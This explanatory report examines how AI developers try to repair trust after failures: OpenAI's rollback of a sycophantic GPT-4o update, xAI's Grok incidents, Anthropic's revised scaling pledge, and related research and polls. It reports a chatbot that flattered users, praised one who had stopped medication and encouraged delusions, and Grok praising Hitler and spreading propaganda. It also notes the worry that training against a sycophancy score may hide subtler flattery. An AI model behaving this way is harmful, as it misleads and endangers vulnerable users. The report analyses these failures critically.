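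Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. However, they measured credibility only after the correction, so their data show that self-correction did better than the alternatives, but not whether trust fell. Judging by their statistics, they analyzed about 102 of the 120 people. Drew also made only one mistake in one conversation, and its correction was scripted, so participants who concluded that Drew learned from its errors had no evidence that it would make fewer.

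If the pattern carries over from chatbots to companies, a developer has a reason to disclose a fault before a journalist or researcher does. Outside scrutiny could then give the public better evidence but leave the developer looking worse than if it had disclosed the fault first.

### How OpenAI withdrew the flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI had begun the release on April 24 and finished it the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth.

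Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of the complaints that followed. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT was insisting they were a divine messenger. The programmer Simon Willison's (2025) favorite example was a user whom ChatGPT encouraged to put $30,000 into selling "shit on a stick".

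By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It was short, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and did not mention any warnings from before the release. Willison found the fact that OpenAI had published an explanation more notable than its contents. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", and that experts warned there was no easy fix.

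On May 2, OpenAI published a fuller, more damaging account. It admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its automated tests had looked good, and so had its A/B tests, which compare how small groups of users respond to different versions. But some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favorable test results over their impressions and launched the update, which it now described as "the wrong call". Willison considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

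The two accounts imply different fixes. If OpenAI had only misread its users' feedback, it needed better training signals, but if managers had also set aside their testers' doubts, the company needed to change how it decides whether to release a model.

### What OpenAI promised

The April 29 post contained these promises:

- Change training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.
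- Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.
- Build more guardrails for honesty and transparency.
- Let more users test models and comment on them before release.
- Expand evaluations to catch problems other than sycophancy.
- Give users more control, including real-time feedback and a choice of default personalities.
- Explore ways to use broader, democratic feedback.

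The May 2 post added more, mostly about how OpenAI approves releases:

- Make sycophancy tests part of the deployment process.
- Explicitly approve each model's behavior, and block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, even if A/B tests look good.
- In some cases, add an "alpha" test phase that users can opt into.
- Give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
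- Improve automated evaluations and A/B tests.
- Better measure how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.
- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- Make people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice a more meaningful part of safety work.

### What became of the promises

Three months later, outsiders still could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises. A Georgetown Law brief by four former US government technology officials noted on July 30 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

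The first figures came a week later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a test with fixed messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. OpenAI also conceded that changing a system prompt has less effect than changing the training, so its Sunday-night fix could only have been a stopgap.

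This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept its promises to change its training and to test for sycophancy. However, OpenAI did all the measuring itself, and it compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update. Training against a score can also teach a model to avoid only the flattery that the scorer recognizes. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar worry that removing obvious sycophancy may leave a subtler and more dangerous kind. OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

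OpenAI gave evidence of broader evaluations in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress. OpenAI also created new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. These tests are also relevant to its promise to take personal advice more seriously.

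The sycophancy score is harder to follow after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) both cover mental health, but neither has a heading for sycophancy in its safety section. OpenAI may still run the test before each launch, but outsiders cannot see whether the result has improved or worsened.

The August 2026 card also raises doubts about the promise to block launches. It covers an update to ChatGPT that included a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for paying subscribers. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new version's responses violated OpenAI's policies, up from 3.3% for the model that ChatGPT had been using. OpenAI found no such increase when it tried the model on real users. It went ahead with the launch, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

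This resembles April 2025, when favorable results from users also outweighed a warning from another source. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise after that episode to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good, though the promise did not specify how bad a result would have to be. But the cases differ. OpenAI designed the simulated conversations to be unusually hard, and the new version still did better on them than the version ChatGPT had used in May (85.2%). OpenAI also published the unfavorable result on the day of the launch, which is consistent with its promise to explain the known limitations of updates. In 2025, it disclosed its testers' doubts only after the rollback.

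OpenAI kept its promise of multiple personalities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the company brought back customizable personalities and a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. Giving users more control can therefore bring back some of the agreeableness that caused the original problem.

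The Model Spec offers little evidence of whether fixes worked. It already had a rule against sycophancy before the April update, so a missing rule did not cause the problem. By August 2026 it also had principles for conversations with teenagers, but outsiders need test results to know whether models follow them.

Users can't check several of the other promises because they concern judgments inside the company, such as how much weight managers give to a tester's unease or to long-term satisfaction. Some promises are also worded too loosely to break. OpenAI said it would add an alpha phase "in some cases", so a launch without one would be consistent with that. It also promised only to explore democratic feedback.

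### What emerged later

The *New York Times* investigation gave a less flattering account of the decision to release the update. According to The Decoder's summary, the version that OpenAI internally called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing HH because they found it too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritize engagement.

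OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, managers favored the metrics over the testers' views, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was and what the managers wanted. If the newspaper is right, the May 2 post understated what the company knew, and what had looked like poor testing was closer to the medical advice case in which managers overruled the test.

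OpenAI's rollback reversed a sudden increase in flattery, but the investigation also found that it had restored ChatGPT's March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own. In March, Altman had begun receiving emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before. Some of their conversations involved delusions that the chatbot had encouraged. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself.

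Lawsuits have since challenged GPT-4o as a whole. On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released the model prematurely despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to Remember Who Did What (誰が何をしたか覚えていよう), a Japanese site that tracks such cases and cites the Associated Press. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that the suit by Raine's parents was bringing the issue before a jury.

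In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their suits challenge, among other things, how ChatGPT earns users' trust, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. These claims are unproven, but the litigation could reveal the internal messages that Georgetown Law asked about in 2025. Those messages would help settle whether the testers' warning was vague or explicit.

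OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). Users who thought the rollback had solved the problem could have kept using the model until it was removed.

### Where rollbacks fall short

A developer can withdraw a model only from computers it controls. If it has published the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, anyone who downloaded them has a working copy. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. Had GPT-4o's weights been public, a company selling AI companions could have kept the flattering version because its customers enjoyed it. Even a model that stays on the developer's servers can exist in several versions at once.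 When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, the July versions remained in use in its coding and work products. A developer that withdraws a faulty version from one product has to check the others too.

Users may also want the old version back. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to retire GPT-4o and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, which caused an immediate backlash. Surge AI, a company that sells data for training AI, described complaints that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic, and less personable and engaging than GPT-4o. People who miss a model may regard the withdrawal itself as a breach of trust, so the same decision can reassure some users and alienate others. The developer must also decide whether a popular version is good for the people who like it. The April 2025 update did well in A/B tests because users liked it, so users' wish to keep a model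 is weak evidence that it is safe.

A rollback does not undo harm already done. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Someone whom it had encouraged on Saturday to stop taking medication would have found a more balanced chatbot on Wednesday, but no sign that the earlier advice came from a faulty version. Georgetown Law asked how, if at all, OpenAI had informed the people affected. A blog post is a poor way to reach them, and Sen and Lee point out that retractions on webpages often miss those who saw the original error. Their experiment suggests having the chatbot itself raise the error in the conversations where it gave the bad advice. That would be worse for the developer than a blog post, because it would alert users to a mistake that many of them had never noticed.

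The speed of a rollback is better evidence of how a company monitors a product after launch than of how it tests beforehand. OpenAI recognized the flattery problem within two days of completing the release and restored the old version by the fifth day, which suggests that it watched its product closely and was willing to admit a mistake. But users had noticed the flattery within days without special tools, so a modest test could probably have caught it before release. Speed also depends on the kind of fault. Absurd praise spreads quickly in screenshots, whereas a user's growing dependence on a chatbot may take months to become visible. By then, the developer may have no earlier version free of the fault.

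## What happens when promises are repeated or broken

A rollback can reverse a change to a model, but not the habits that led a company to release it. A developer can only promise to change those. Promises are easy to make, and OpenAI published about 15 of them within four days of starting to withdraw its flattering update. A first promise can restore trust quickly, but one that follows a lie or another failure does much less and sometimes does harm.

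### Promises after losses and after lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured trust with a money game. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, each played seven rounds with an unseen partner. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it on. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was fictitious, scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants saw these decisions even in rounds when they had kept their money.

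Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received notes in which the partner falsely said it would return $12. Before the third round, some got a promise that the partner would always return $9, some got an apology, some got both and some got neither. The table shows, in percentage points, how the lies and the promise changed the chance that a participant would pass the money. The second row combines two of the published estimates.

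| Effect on passing | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long term (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise after earlier lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Lies, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

For participants who had lost money but had not been lied to, the promise helped trust recover faster but did not change the level it finally reached. Without a promise, a few rounds of fair play eventually restored trust to the same level. For those who had been lied to, the promise did little at first, and the damage to trust lasted. Both groups saw the same payments, so the lasting difference came from the two false notes. Schweitzer and colleagues think the notes removed any doubt that the partner had acted deliberately.

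An apology alone, which expressed remorse but included no explanation, promise or compensation, had no reliable effect on passing after either kind of treatment. The accountant's apology in Kim and colleagues' experiments did include a promise that the offense would not happen again, so some of the benefit that researchers credit to apologies may come from promises.

A kept promise improved the partner's reputation. At the end of the game, participants rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability out of 7. Among those who had heard no lies, the average rating was 3.48 without a message and 4.77 with the promise. Among those who had heard lies, the promise raised the average only from 2.21 to 2.65.

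Lying would have paid only in the short term. Averaged across all the messages, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 per round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who took the money without lying. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 per round and the other partner $6.48. Lying would therefore have brought in an extra $7.14 and then cost $2.53 per round, so the profit would have been gone by the third round of fair play. A developer that expects to keep its users for years has more to lose from a false promise than a start-up that may not survive until its next release.

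Participants seem to have understood this. They passed less often when they learned that the seventh round would be the last, and the promise alone did not reliably prevent the drop, even though it explicitly covered that round.

The experiment measured students' trust in an anonymous partner, under conditions that made trust easier to recover than it often is. The participants saw every fair payment, but someone who abandons a chatbot after a failure won't see it behave well later. Schweitzer and colleagues also suspected that a second betrayal, after a period of good conduct, might do far more damage than the first.

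### How far confidence should fall

A calculation shows how much force a promise should lose when earlier ones have failed. Suppose a user is 70% confident that a developer is reliable. Assume that reliable developers keep 90% of their corrective promises and unreliable ones 40%. The chance that this developer will keep its next promise is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

If the developer breaks the promise, Bayes' rule lowers the user's confidence that it is reliable to:

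(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

The chance that it will keep the next promise is then:

0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.54

After a second breach, the user's confidence that the developer is reliable falls to 0.06, and the chance that the developer will keep its next promise falls to 0.43. A third breach lowers that chance by less than three percentage points, because the user is already almost sure that the developer is unreliable, and even unreliable developers keep 40% of their promises.

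The promise itself loses value faster than these figures fall. If a developer of either kind would make the same change 40% of the time without a promise, the promise adds 35 percentage points to the chance of a change at first, 14 after one breach and only 3 after two. A user can therefore reasonably give the third promise little weight.

A developer can regain trust after breaking a promise, but only slowly. Each kept promise multiplies the odds that the developer is reliable by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each broken one divides them by 6, so it takes three kept promises to make up for one breach and five to make up for two. These figures assume that users can find out whether the developer kept its word.

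The calculation also gives every promise equal weight. A company could keep a dozen promises about settings and menus but break one about dangerous medical advice, and few people would call that a good record.

### Robots that fail again

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) studied repeated failures. In the study, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes, according to *Robot*, the University of Michigan's account of the research. The robot responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness overall, or its perceived ability and integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, while denials were the least effective throughout.

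Early results from *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, a study of self-driving ground vehicles, were similar. Promises helped to repair people's belief in the vehicle's benevolence, but not in its ability or integrity. That makes sense, because a promise expresses an intention. Users may believe that a developer wants to fix its chatbot and still doubt that it can.

Robert said the result supported the adage "three strikes and you're out", but the experiment stopped at three mistakes, so it can't show whether the third is a turning point. The incomplete recovery may also have been warranted, because a coworker that has just made its third mistake is less reliable than it first appeared, whatever it says about the next attempt.

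There is some evidence that a broken promise is worse than no promise. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), a robot repeatedly failed by giving signals that did not match its words. Trust fell more when the robot had promised to do better and then failed again than when it had offered only a general apology. The promise seems to have raised the standard people judged it by. A follow-up, *Broken Trust*, replaced the robot with a human actor and found that repeated failures significantly lowered trust in the human too. Echo, the robot in Sebo and colleagues' shooting game, also broke a promise, but it had made that promise to every player, so the results don't isolate the promise's effect on trust.

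Trust also depends on whether repeated failures are the same or different. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Some people saw it make the same mistake each time, such as freezing or failing to grasp a piece, while others saw three different mistakes. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness and intelligence fell less when the mistake was always the same, perhaps because people could attribute it to a single cause and learn to expect it.

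A developer probably can't count on this leniency once it has made a promise, because the puzzle robot never promised to stop freezing. If a company says it has fixed a fault and the fault comes back, users know that the company was wrong or lying. If a different fault appears, the company may technically have kept its promise, but users learn that it has other problems.

### Repeated apologies to Uber riders

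Studies of robots and students provide indirect evidence about companies. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) studied a real company, the ride-hailing firm Uber, and 1.5 million of its customers. Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber. They estimated that customers whose trips ran very late spent 5–10% less with Uber afterwards than similar customers whose trips arrived on time.

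The experiment ran for several months of 2017 in six of Uber's largest markets. An hour after a trip that arrived roughly 10 to 15 minutes later than predicted, Uber sent some customers an email. The email gave a basic apology, admitted that the estimate was Uber's fault, promised to do better, or did not apologize, and it came with or without a $5 coupon. A control group received nothing. The researchers tracked customers' spending, net of discounts, over the next 84 days.

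Apologies alone did not reliably increase spending. A basic apology with a coupon raised it by about 1.5% in the first week, but a coupon without an apology worked equally well, so the increase seems to have come mostly from the money. Coupons sent after a late trip also did better than $5 promotions that Uber sent at random times in a parallel experiment. Cohen and colleagues found much the same at Via, a rival company, where an apology without a coupon had no significant effect.

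The commitment to do better fared poorly. People who received it without a coupon spent about 1.6% less than the control group over 56 days, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. With a coupon, it produced a small gain in the first week that disappeared by the end of the study. The groups that received this message were much smaller than the others, so these estimates are less precise.

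Some customers had a second or third late trip, and Uber apologized again to a random selection of them. The second apology made no significant difference. A third apology with a coupon reduced spending and the number of trips, compared with customers who had three late trips but only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues conclude that an apology acts as a promise. Customers expect better service after it, and they think less of the company if the service doesn't improve.

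That explanation fits Nesset and colleagues' result. But if broken promises were the whole problem, a third apology without a coupon should also have backfired, and it had no significant effect. More customers may have noticed the emails with coupons, because the subject lines advertised the $5. Only about 30% of the emails were opened, so most customers didn't see the wording of the apologies.

Spending is also a more direct measure of reliance than of trust. A late ride is a minor competence failure, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to more serious failures. Many would find a coupon insulting if it came from a company whose chatbot had encouraged someone to stop taking medication.

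### What makes a promise informative

Halperin and colleagues based their experiment on a theory of costly signals. In the theory, customers don't know whether a company is good or bad, and they can't tell from a late ride because traffic could have caused it. An apology helps only if good companies are more likely to make it than bad ones. If apologies are free, every company will apologize and customers will learn nothing from them.

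Customers can learn something from an apology that costs the company money if good companies gain more than bad ones from keeping a customer. Suppose a good company earns $60 from persuading a customer to stay, while a bad one earns $20 because the customer soon discovers that it is bad and leaves. If an apology raises the chance of staying by 25 percentage points, it is worth $15 to the good company and $5 to the bad one. If the apology costs $10, only the good company gains by making it.

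The theory also predicts that apologies matter most when customers are unsure about a company. Apologies should therefore work better early in a relationship and least well after moderately bad failures, which customers are most likely to blame on the company. In the Uber data, apologies were least effective after moderately late trips, as predicted, but results were mixed on whether they worked better early in a relationship.

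A promise that costs nothing to make can still be a costly signal if breaking it is expensive. In one version of the theory, a company that apologizes accepts that its customers will leave immediately if it fails again. Good companies can accept these terms because they expect to improve. But once a company has shown that it is good by accepting them, customers have little reason to leave over one more failure, which makes their threat to leave less credible. Halperin and colleagues suggest that emotions may keep the threat credible.

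An unreliable developer will keep a promise only if the chance of being caught breaking it, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from breaking it. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must be above 25%. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed 100. If the penalty is only 8 because most users would stay whatever happened, even certain detection would not deter the developer.

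Above the 25% threshold, users can rely on the promise without trusting the developer, because even an unreliable developer has a reason to keep it. Below the threshold, users learn almost nothing from the promise about whether the developer is reliable, since reliable and unreliable developers will both make it. A user who was 70% confident that the developer was reliable before hearing the promise should still be 70% confident afterwards.

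A promise can also be informative because some developers are unwilling to make it. Suppose every reliable developer would make the promise, but only three in ten unreliable ones would, because the others know they couldn't keep it and that outsiders would notice. Hearing the promise should then raise the user's confidence that the developer is reliable from 70% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 89%.

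The effects of repeating or breaking a promise depend partly on whether its wording lets people check it. OpenAI's promise of an extra test phase was worded too loosely for anyone to show that the company had broken it. Anyone can check a promise to publish a named document by a certain date, but developers may prefer to make such specific promises about less important things.

### Grok's promises in 2025

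The 2025 record of xAI's chatbot, Grok, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken a promise. In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized prompt change that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

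Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that day that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it on X. In a longer statement on July 12, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and attributed the posts to an update that had restored outdated instructions. The instructions encouraged Grok to offend people and to echo the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones.

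| What xAI said it would do or had done | What followed |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts (May) | xAI published them on the code-sharing site GitHub within days. |
| Stop employees from changing prompts without review (May) | Outsiders could not check this. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorized. |
| Monitor Grok's answers around the clock (May) | The faulty update was active for 16 hours in July. |
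| Block hate speech before Grok posts it (July) | In November, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. |
| Remove the outdated code and rebuild the system (July) | Outsiders could not inspect the work. |
| Publish the new system prompt (July) | xAI published it. |

xAI did best on the promises that anyone could check, as the deterrence calculation predicts. Publishing the prompts was also useful. In July, journalists found a published instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and xAI deleted it. But publication only let people see some of the instructions. It did not ensure that anyone at xAI had tested them.

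The promise about unauthorized changes is harder to judge. Read literally, xAI may have kept it, because the company's own update caused the July failure. If so, the review process either approved the update or did not cover that part of the system. Most users probably took the May statement to mean that Grok would stop spreading racist propaganda, and by that standard the company failed within eight weeks. Narrow promises are easier to keep but give users less reason to expect good behavior.

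Under the earlier assumptions, someone who counted July as the first breach would give xAI a 54% chance of keeping its next promise, and someone who also counted November would give it 43%. A reader who took the promises literally might count only one breach or none. Most of the disagreement about a company like xAI is over how many breaches to count, which the calculation can't determine.

The changing explanations did not help. By the end of July, xAI had blamed a careless employee, an unauthorized change and outdated code. When Grok claimed in November that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, Musk blamed users for manipulating it with adversarial prompts. Each explanation may be true, but if people react to Grok as they did to the puzzle robot, a series of different faults damages trust more than one familiar fault, because it suggests a general lack of control.

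xAI also missed a deadline that it had set for itself. In February 2025, it published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. It published the final version in August, about three months late and after it had launched a major new model, Grok 4.

In the July episode, detection was almost certain, because Grok's posts were public. The penalty is less clear. On July 14, six days after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI. Officials had presumably chosen the companies earlier, but the announcement suggests that a developer can keep an important customer after a public failure. In January 2026, Grok was at the center of another scandal, over sexualized images of real people.

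### How often companies keep public commitments

One company's record could be unusual, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple. In 2023, fifteen of them signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple signed in 2024. These were general pledges rather than responses to a particular failure, but they show whether companies keep promises when there is no penalty for breaking them.

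The commitments were too vague to check as written, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 specific indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behavior. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (equivalent to 4). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

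Companies scored worst on the commitment to secure model weights, averaging 17%. Only five of the 16 earned any points: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that they broke 47% of their promises. Companies may have protected their model weights without saying how, since describing their defenses could help thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so a commitment about weights barely applied to them. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice that it followed badly. The scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company may already have been doing the testing it promised.

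The scores are better evidence of how much outsiders can find out. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so a company that ignored some of them had little reason to fear detection. A high score also did not guarantee good conduct, since OpenAI released its flattering update less than four months after the period the scores cover.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety policies on severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the pledge, and METR counted 12 that had published such a policy by December 2025. This count is easier to interpret than the White House scores because a policy is either public or not. But it treats a vague policy the same as a demanding one, and it doesn't measure whether companies follow their policies.

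### Anthropic's revised pledge

Companies can also openly withdraw a commitment before they have to act on it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and it committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version that dropped this commitment to stop on its own. The company said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and it promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone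 if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued.

There are good reasons not to call this a broken promise. The policy had always allowed revisions with the approval of Anthropic's board. In a version from October 2024, Anthropic warned that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without adequate protection. Anthropic also announced and explained the change, unlike the liar in Schweitzer and colleagues' game, who said one thing while doing another. And if circumstances had made the old pledge harmful, consistency would have been a poor reason to keep it.

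The case against Anthropic is that a pledge to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Competition was the most predictable of those reasons, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Some employees may also have joined because of the pledge, and some policymakers may have seen less need for a law. Announcing the change did not undo those decisions. The new conditions also leave Anthropic to judge whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the new pledge. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that raised an alarm.

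Whether to count the revision as a breach depends on what someone wants to predict. The revision is weak evidence that Anthropic lies about its policies, since a dishonest company could have kept the old text and quietly ignored it. It is stronger evidence about whether Anthropic will accept a large burden that its competitors avoid. For predicting that, a pledge withdrawn before it takes effect is as useless as a broken one. In the running example, the chance that the company's next burdensome pledge will hold should fall from 75% toward 54%, while confidence in its candor might hardly change.

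The new promises vary in how much they reveal about Anthropic's trustworthiness. A missing risk report would be obvious, so even a company with little regard for its word would have a reason to publish one. A failure to delay a model would be much harder to detect, because whether a delay was required would depend on what Anthropic's leaders privately believed about the risk and their competitors.

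## What the public says and what users do after failures

A developer that breaks a promise faces consequences only if someone imposes them, which users can do by leaving. Many Americans tell pollsters they distrust AI companies, yet the number of Americans who use AI keeps rising. Users did leave ChatGPT in noticeable numbers in early 2026, but in response to a military contract rather than a malfunction.

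### What the polls asked and found

American surveys from 2026 do not show a single trend. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey from February, and its *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports on one from November. The other figures in the table come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup with Bentley University, 2026), *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin for Morning Consult, 2026), *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers), and *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026).

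| Survey | Interviews | Subject of the question | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 17–23 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none (2024) | 59% |
| Gallup | 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% had "a lot" or "some" (2025) | 27% |
| Laughlin | 1,048 adults, May 6 | Trust in AI in general | 27% had none at all (August 2025) | 36% |
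| Rutgers | 5,154 adults, July 5 to August 1 | Confidence in AI to act in the public interest | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | Opinion of AI | 42% favorable, 51% unfavorable (September) | 46% favorable, 45% unfavorable |
| Ludwig | November | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interests | – | 33% |

The Morning Consult and Gallup questions both cover more than trust in AI developers. Someone who mainly fears strangers with deepfake software could tell Morning Consult that they don't trust AI at all and still think well of OpenAI. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank that uses it to screen loan applications.

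Pew's total did not change, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. In the Rutgers survey, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Much of this movement probably has more to do with politics than with failures, since a chatbot's bad behavior is unlikely to reassure one party while alarming the other.

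In Gallup's survey, trust in businesses fell most among young adults. The share of people aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Across all ages, trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Only 13% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies respond quickly when their products cause harm, and only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. These low figures partly reflect a general reluctance to praise the industry, since only 31% agreed with even the most popular favorable statement, that the companies make information easier to access. When respondents were asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, distrust exceeded trust by 14 points for AI companies and by 28 points for the federal government.

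Public failures do not always lower trust in the industry. Morning Consult also tracks net trust in ten leading AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average rose from 6.2 points at the start of 2025 to 12.1 in October, even though OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and Grok praised Hitler during that period. It then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with headlines about AI layoffs, deepfakes, and mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots.

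### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

Pew's February survey and Morning Consult's May survey came before OpenAI's admission on July 21, 2026, so they don't measure how people reacted to it. Gallup's article gives only the year of its survey.

In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. 财联社's *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, put the figure at 52%, the highest since Pew began asking in 2021. Pew finished its interviews on June 28, before the break-in, so this record was not a response to it, though readers could easily have connected the two because of the publication date.

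Public opinion on the pace of AI hardly changed. In Pew's February survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The pollsters and wording differ, so this comparison could miss a small change, but it probably would have shown a large one.

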